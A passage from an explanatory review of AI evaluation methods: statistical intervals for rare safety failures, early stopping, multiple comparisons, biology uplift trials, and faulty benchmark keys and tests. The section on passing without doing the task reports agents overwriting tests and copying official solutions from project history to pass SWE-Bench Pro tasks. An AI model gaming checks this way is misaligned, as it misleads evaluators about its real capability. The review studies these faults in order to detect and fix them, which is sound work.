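and the bound is about 7%. Running each scenario a million times would raise the effective sample size only to 40. If the team instead wrote 1,000 independent scenarios and ran each once, the bound really would be 0.3%.

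The design effect is only an approximation here, and the team can't estimate the correlation from its own results because all 1,000 outcomes are identical. It has to use results that include failures, from either an earlier model or a similar test. Without them, the cautious choice is to count each scenario as a single trial, which gives a bound of about 14%.

Some evidence suggests that safety failures cluster in this way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times per model. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs there were no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. Three clean runs don't show that a prompt is safe, since one that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three. Repeated runs therefore help measure the failure rate in a scenario the evaluator already suspects is dangerous,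 but they don't uncover dangerous scenarios nobody has written.

When there are some failures, the evaluator should report an exact interval, calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of failures. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to the user's state, found 13 failures in 360 safety cases rated by people, a rate of 3.6% with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%.

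The same study shows that comparing rare events may reveal little. The model failed in 6 of 72 cases with an added system for guiding its replies, and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 15.7 points. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the possible increase in failures as a hypothesis for further work. If the true rates were the ones observed, a study would need about 150 cases in each condition, twice as many as this one had, for 80% power.

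### Intervals for small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few results or when almost all of them are the same. For a test with 20 questions, different methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
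|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible range for 18 correct answers and no uncertainty for 20. The Wilson interval avoids this by including the true success rates that are compatible with the result, with the uncertainty calculated separately for each rate. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results.

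Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations to measure how often different types of interval contain the true success rate. The evaluations had 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and their true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at all four sizes.

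Bowyer and colleagues call this a "fairly catastrophic failure". That seems accurate for 10 questions but exaggerated for 100, where the intervals miss the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, since this depends on the data. They argue for abandoning it mainly because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples.

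In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a larger set of simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items. For pass-or-fail results, the normal approximation did even worse than in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, with coverage of 69% at 15 items and 91% at 100. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, coverage was 85% at 15 items and 95% at 100.

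The simulated success rates probably explain most of this difference. Seven of the twelve rates in Arawjo's simulations were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal approximation is worst. Only about a fifth of the rates in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations were that extreme. The normal approximation may therefore be good enough for an ordinary capability test with 100 questions, but Arawjo's simulations are the better guide for a safety test in which almost every run passes.

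**Bootstrap intervals.** The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of new samples from the observed results. Miller considers it unnecessary for large, simple evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues found that it performs about as badly as the normal approximation in small ones, and Arawjo strongly advises against using it for fewer than 100 items. It fails at the extremes because, if a model gets 20 out of 20, every new sample also contains 20 correct answers.

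Arawjo found better results on real data, where bootstrap intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true value 86% of the time with 15 items, 94% with 50 and 95% with 80. So the warning is sound for very small or lopsided samples but stricter than necessary for others. Still, there is little reason to use the bootstrap for a simple success rate when the Wilson interval is available.

**Bayesian intervals.** Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for anything more complicated than a single success rate. For grouped questions, their Bayesian model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same statistical model they used to analyse it, which favours the Bayesian method. They also tested it with mismatched assumptions about success rates and found that it generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. These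 results support using Bayesian intervals, but they don't justify expecting a 95% interval to contain the true value 95% of the time on real tasks.

The clearest disagreement is over how to compare two models that answer the same pass-or-fail questions. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 97.9% of the time on average and 91.7% in the worst case, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Bonett–Price also ran much faster, but the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% of cases versus 20%).

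These gaps are small, and either method is a reasonable choice below 100 questions. Arawjo found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Bonett–Price is a normal approximation with a small adjustment to the counts, so its success suggests that the approximation often needs only a minor correction.

For an upper-bound claim about safety, the exact interval is the safest choice, though it is somewhat wider than the Wilson interval. In Arawjo's simulations of single success rates, the exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, while the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 91%.

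**Mixed models.** Keller and colleagues analyse many AI models together, using a generalized linear mixed model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time. They tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, but with narrower intervals.

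The narrower intervals come from extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty varies, and are trustworthy only if those assumptions roughly hold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which applies a similar method to six language models, reports that its first attempt specified the statistical model incorrectly. Arawjo avoids mixed models because they are hard to fit to small samples. Mixed models therefore suit an institute that tests many language models on the same few hundred questions better than a team that tests one on 30 tasks.

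### Stopping when the result looks good

All the methods so far assume that the evaluator chose the sample size without looking at the results. Suppose a team needs 299 clean runs to claim that a model misbehaves less than 1% of the time. The model misbehaves on run 120, and the team finds a reason to discard the batch and start again. A model that misbehaves in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing any one batch, but about an 18% chance of passing at least one of four, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

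The same thing happens, less visibly, when a team checks its results as they come in and stops as soon as a difference becomes significant. If there is no real difference and the team checks at five evenly spaced points, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs in advance and report every batch. If the team retrains the model after a failure, it can fairly start a new test, but it should use new scenarios, because the retraining may have fixed the model's behavior only in the old ones.

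A team that wants to keep checking its results can use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, no matter how often the team checks.

For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new scaffold raises a model's success rate above 50%, and hopes for 60%. They start with a value of 1 and multiply it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after every success and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after every failure. If the true rate is 50%, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and claim an improvement as soon as it reaches 20. If the true rate is 60%, this takes about 150 independent runs on average.

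A conventional one-sided test with 80% power would need about the same number, but the e-value test can need many more when the results are unfavorable by chance. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such tests are closely related to existing statistical methods, including a sequential test devised by Abraham Wald.

Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't automatically solve the problem of early stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are unaffected by it only under specific conditions, despite a common belief that they always are.

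### Picking the best of many comparisons

A team that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real differences. Comparing every pair of ten models already takes 45 comparisons. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 model-prompt combinations, which form 780 pairs.

One remedy is to name the main comparison before running the test. That comparison then needs no correction for multiple testing, and the others can serve as ideas for later studies. Another is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and measure it on a fresh set, as evaluators should when tuning prompts. This also removes the upward bias in the winner's score, which a stricter significance test doesn't.

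If all the comparisons matter, the evaluator can set a stricter significance threshold. With m comparisons, the Šidák correction replaces the usual 5% with 1 − 0.95^(1/m). For the 45 pairs among ten models, the threshold is about 0.1%, which makes each interval about two-thirds wider. Detecting the same difference with the same power then takes a little over twice as many questions.

Arawjo recommends this correction for confidence intervals in small samples. For significance tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo also recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which loses less power because it uses the correlation between models that answer the same questions.

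Testing many comparisons with e-values still requires a correction. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that e-values solve the problem of looking repeatedly over time, but not of looking in many places at once. An average of several e-values is still a valid e-value, however closely related the comparisons are, so a team can use the average to test whether any of the comparisons has an effect.

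Corrections for multiple comparisons need particular care in safety tests because they reduce false alarms but also make real harm harder to detect. In *PresenceBench*, the p-value for the difference between 6 and 1 failures was 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after it. The corrected value doesn't show that the added system was harmless, though a developer could cite it that way. Even the uncorrected interval includes an increase of almost 16 percentage points in the failure rate, and correction would make it wider.

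## What can trials with human participants establish?

A trial with human participants can show how much access to an AI model helps people do something, which a test of the model alone cannot. Two prominent trials on biological misuse reported no statistically significant benefit, but each could reliably detect only a large benefit.

In these trials, often called human uplift studies, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups:

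uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results too large to be due to chance probably comes from the model. NAAIMES defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as having only the internet.

Claims about misuse depend on this comparison. A model's dangerous advice adds little if people can easily find it online or can't follow it. Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it scored below experts on biology tests. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the second trial described below, points out in a post for METR (2026) that models now beat experts on most of those tests, so a developer needs other evidence.

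Uplift trials are usually small because each data point requires a person to work for hours or weeks. In biology trials, each participant may also learn something dangerous, which gives researchers a reason to recruit as few people as possible.

### OpenAI's study with 100 participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored each answer's accuracy out of 10.

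Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

With 25 people per group, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, one for each task in each cohort, the difference would have to be about 1 standard deviation for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

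Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was inappropriate because the study had one obvious question, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. According to a footnote in the study, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. Marcus is right if total accuracy was the main measure from the start, but not if someone picked it after seeing the results.

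OpenAI didn't give a confidence interval, which would have been more useful than either verdict. It is unclear whether the footnote refers to the experts. If it does, the standard error was at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval would reach no higher than about 1.9 points, which is well above the 0.88 that OpenAI called mild.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain slightly better experts could lead on every one. Marcus also notes that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

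OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It had said in the study that GPT-4 might help experts, and warned that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, when missing a real risk could be much worse. Others still read the result as showing no effect. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said the model was "no more risky than online search". The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* had the same message in its title, although its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

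### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Good written answers don't show that someone could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial from the summer of 2025 that tested laboratory work directly. The participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All 153 had the internet, and 77 of them also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

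The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together represent part of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The differences and intervals below were calculated from the published results using Newcombe's method, which suits small counts.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
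|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6 (−5 to +18) |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. Almost everyone in both groups failed, which left too few successes to compare, a problem known as a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

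The trial provides little information about the relative change in success rate. The success rate with AI access was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial is more informative about absolute changes. The interval excludes an increase of much more than 7 percentage points, whereas the researchers had planned for about 22. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the result. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gap of 15 points. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, expected a gap of only about 8 points, barely outside the interval.

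Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect, and that a more precise answer needs a larger sample. Both statements are fair if a large effect means 15 or 20 percentage points. But the data are also compatible with an increase from 6.6% to 13%, which would nearly double the number of novices who succeed.

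The forecasters mostly did not take the result to mean "no effect". Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction makes sense for people who had expected much more uplift than the trial found.

### What to do when few people finish

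Researchers can measure partial progress as well as completion. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Partial progress doesn't guarantee success, and in molecular cloning the AI group led at every step except the last.

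Another option is to pool results across tasks. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is narrower than the original because the model uses results from easier tasks to estimate success on harder ones. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a replacement for the main result.

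The result most favourable to AI also calls for caution. Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. With all participants included, the difference narrowly missed significance. Excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created, since the weakest participants may drop out of one group more than the other.

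For a safety claim, it is better to decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying and check whether the whole confidence interval falls below that amount. Suppose a developer wants to rule out an increase of more than 5 percentage points, and about 6% of people succeed with or without the model. The developer would need about 280 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling that increase out, nearly four times as many as in the laboratory trial.

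It's hard to decide how much uplift is worrying. OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. One way to start is to ask forecasters. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, but a developer that collects them before a trial has less room to choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

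### Participants' skill is part of elicitation

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the people who use it. If they ask poor questions or ignore good answers, the measured uplift will be lower than more skilled users could get. The participants therefore do part of the elicitation that prompts and scaffolds do in an automated test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks that people can do on a computer. Novices with AI models beat experts on three of four benchmarks, but the models often did better alone than with a novice. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with science backgrounds did the coding and agentic ones. Because the first group had only ten people, its results give limited evidence about novices in general, even if each person answered many questions.

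In the laboratory trial, everyone received four hours of training before the groups were assigned, but participants' use of the models still ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Heavier users didn't do significantly better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues see as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. This evidence is weak because the odds ratio for heavier use had a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so there could have been a sizable benefit. Struggling participants may also ask for more help, which would hide a benefit.

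OpenAI's study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and spent time trying to get round its refusals. Marcus took the experts' apparently larger gain as a sign that they were the greater concern, but the difference may have come from the version they used.

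Detecting a difference in uplift between two equal halves of a trial's participants takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. Hong and colleagues found no sign that uplift varied with participants' experience in biology or AI, but their trial was too small to provide much evidence either way.

A trial with ordinary novices can estimate how much ordinary novices would gain from a model. To estimate an upper bound on misuse, researchers should add a group with extensive training or specialised tools, and report how well the model does alone where the task allows. Otherwise, a low result may only mean that the participants were bad at using AI. Experts need separate trials, which Righetti expects to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

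### When the control group already uses AI

People in the control group may use AI anyway, and people in the AI group may not bother. If a share a of the AI group and a share c of the control group use it, and it helps users equally in both groups, then

measured uplift = (a − c) × uplift from using the model

If 80% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, the trial measures only half the true uplift. Detecting this smaller effect takes about four times as many people.

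Hong and colleagues limited this problem by blocking AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions. OpenAI threatened to disqualify control participants who used AI and had someone watch the experts' screens. It let people in the GPT-4 groups ignore the model, and some did. OpenAI defended this as realistic, since criminals may also fail to use a helpful tool. This design is reasonable for estimating the effect of access, but it can understate how much someone who uses the model would gain.

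A control group that is blocked from using AI becomes less realistic as AI use becomes more common. A control group without AI shows how much AI adds in total, while one with existing public models shows how much a new model adds to them. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably care most about what the new model adds. But if every developer compares its new model only with the last one, each increase can look small while the total becomes large. A trial with three groups (no AI, existing AI and the new model) would measure both, but it needs more participants.

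### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Righetti says four new frontier models launched during the laboratory trial. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to the AI group partway through, so the trial measured access to a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

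If a trial shows that an old model gives people a dangerous ability, newer models probably do too. But if the trial finds little uplift, we learn much less about models that are better at the task or easier to use.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so developers can't run one like it before every release. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what results from cheaper benchmarks mean for real users. A developer could release a model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if the developer can reverse the release, which it can't do once the model's weights are public.

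Shared methods would make trials faster to run and easier to compare. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes emerging solutions such as standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, and adds a principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

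Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence") as an initial public draft on 24 November 2026. It is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the recommendations may change before the final version.

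## When are the tasks, answer keys or automatic checks at fault?

Faulty questions, answer keys and tests have distorted published scores by from a few percentage points to more than 80. On PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% after experts removed flawed questions and corrected the marking. Other faults inflate scores, because weak tests let broken software pass and some agents pass by copying the answer.

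### Why wrong keys matter most near the top

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A perfect model then scores about 95%, because it gives the right answer and the key rejects it. More generally,

score = a × (1 − k) + k × m

where a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, k is the share of questions with wrong keys, and m is how often the model's answer happens to match a wrong key.

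If m is 0, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 47.5%, and questions with wrong keys make up about a tenth of its failures. A model with a true accuracy of 98% scores 93.1%, and those questions make up almost three-quarters of its failures.

Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking. If the 98% model has memorised half of the wrong keys, it scores 95.6% and beats the perfect model, which scores 95%. Any score above 95% on this benchmark means the model matched some wrong keys.

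### Errors in expert-written questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the most complete of several audits of Humanity's Last Exam, *HLE-Verified*. They reviewed all 2,500 questions, using subject experts and repeated attempts by AI models. They approved 668 questions as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys.

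On the revised benchmark, seven models scored between 7.8 and 11.5 points higher, but their order stayed the same apart from one broken tie. On the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this gain could be spurious if the AI models used in the review made the same mistakes as the models being tested, although experts made the final decisions.

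Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they examined the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The model was wrong on only 12. In 143 cases the question or answer key was faulty, and in 95 the marking rejected a correct answer. One marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18.

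Answer keys can be wrong even when specialists write them for a new test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and gave each a numerical answer so that a program could mark it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked them, they found that Astra was right each time and their own solutions contained subtle errors.

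Each of those corrections was worth 2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and Astra solved the same 46 plus three more. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three about a quarter of the time. A few uncorrected keys could therefore have changed the comparison.

### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software repairs. A model sees a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. The tests come from the original repair, so they may require details that are not in the description.

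OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

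A model that failed all 82 of those tasks would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had learned about the projects in training. On one task, its reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

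Other audits found that the tests were too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original repair changed, so damage elsewhere in the software can go unnoticed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 20% of the repairs that had passed. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

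Earlier audits found fewer bad repairs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing repairs were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and fixed the program that reads the test results, which changed 11 of 45 places in the ranking. The estimates depend on which systems the auditors examine and how thoroughly they check the repairs. Added tests can be too strict, so they need checking too.

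In February 2026 OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To score that high, the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, and others may have been solved by copying.

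### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) introduces the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which separates two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that the check records a pass only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed in the paper, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

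Some of the faults were large:

- On the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Those tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the check only confirmed that the booking records were unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.
- In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing any job.
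- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because it varied the numbers in its test data but not their arrangement.
- In the web browsing part of OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

An agent could exploit these faults. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents actually did in 3,810 passing runs. It counted a SWE-Bench Pro task as compromised if any passing run deliberately exploited the evaluation. Most often, the agent did this by finding the official solution in the project's stored history. The share of compromised tasks rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

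The share then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the fall may have come from differences between runs in whether agents could reach the stored history or the internet. Still, a mid-2026 score on this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the passes were genuine.

### Finding the faults

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that listed every possible answer, and found that this could inflate τ-bench scores by 40%. A second check is to run each task's reference solution, which should pass. If one fails, the environment or the test is broken. Evaluators should repeat both checks over time if a benchmark depends on outside websites or software.

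A test can be too strict even if the reference solution passes it. In SWE-bench, the original repairs pass even the tests that reject other valid repairs. To find this fault, evaluators can give the instructions to several skilled people who have not seen the solution. The instructions are ambiguous if these people interpret the task differently, and the test is too strict if their correct solutions fail.

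CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems whose official answers are not public. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on it was 32%. Ansari and colleagues marked the model's answers to 56 of the 70 problems against solutions that their own experts had derived independently, and it scored 83% before they had changed any of the questions.

Evaluators should read transcripts of both passes and failures. Failures can reveal unclear instructions and spurious failures, and passes can reveal leaked answers and lucky guesses. Zhu and colleagues found one fault in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often. The agents had found a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

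In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated that to rule out a fault affecting 5% of runs, a person who notices 80% of cases has to read about 75 transcripts and find none. An AI scanner that notices half of cases needs about 120. The team's scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some faults that people would probably have missed, but the scanners' accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks and types of fault.

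Transcripts are less useful for finding weak tests, because a run that ends in a subtly wrong repair can look normal. Catching the error requires better tests or an expert who checks the repair itself.

After closing a shortcut, evaluators need to test the fix with new runs. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected test material but left another copy in the environment. Replaying the old run suggested the problem was solved, but an agent found the other copy in one of seven new runs. New runs also show whether the task is still possible. When the team cut off internet access in a robot modelling task, only one of nine new attempts passed, and it did so without cheating.

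Correcting a benchmark changes what its scores mean, so each score needs a version number, and models are comparable only on the same version. Zhai and colleagues, for example, recorded which part of each question they had changed and why, and published the 689 unresolved questions as a separate group. If a correction changes the instructions, evaluators have to run the models again, not just regrade the old answers.

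### The bias from repairing only failures

Evaluators tend to look for faults in the task, answer key or automatic check when a good model fails. If they review only failures, they correct errors that lowered the score but miss those that raised it.

Suppose a model truly solves 70 of 100 tasks. The tests wrongly reject 10 of its good solutions and wrongly accept 10 bad ones, so it still scores 70%. An evaluator who reviews only the 30 failures will restore the 10 good solutions and report 80%. Reviewing the passes too would bring the score back to 70%.

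The physics audit carries this risk because Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the 98 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed in an earlier set of runs. They dropped 86 of them as faulty and kept the other 104 physics questions without review. The model's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, entirely because there were fewer questions. Those scores are equivalent to about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after.

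Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but some of the unreviewed questions may be faulty too. Removing only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed also favours that model over others. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3, and some of that increase may be an artefact of the selection.

The same study has stronger evidence from CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials. The experts reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly, then repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%, so large gains don't depend on reviewing only failures.

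The risk is smaller in TheoPhysEval, although the experts rechecked their solutions because Astra disagreed with them. A model is unlikely to match a wrong numerical answer by chance, so few undeserved passes should remain. A model and an expert could still make the same mistake, since some experts used AI tools to solve their problems. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and they widened the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. This was fair if those conventions were all legitimate, but listing the acceptable ones before looking at the answers would have been safer.

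Separate teams have found scoring errors in opposite directions on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined tasks that a model often failed and found tests that were too strict, so its corrections would raise scores. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that many repairs that had passed were wrong, and their corrections lowered scores. Neither audit measured the combined effect of both kinds of error on scores.

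An evaluator who can't review every run can take random samples of both passes and failures and estimate

corrected score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

where p is the original pass rate, f is the share of sampled passes that were undeserved, and g is the share of sampled failures that should have passed. In the example with 100 tasks, f is 10/70 and g is 10/30, which gives the true score of 70%. The reviewers should apply the same rules to both samples and, where possible, judge each solution before they learn whether it passed or which model produced it.

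## How should scores given by a language model be checked and corrected?

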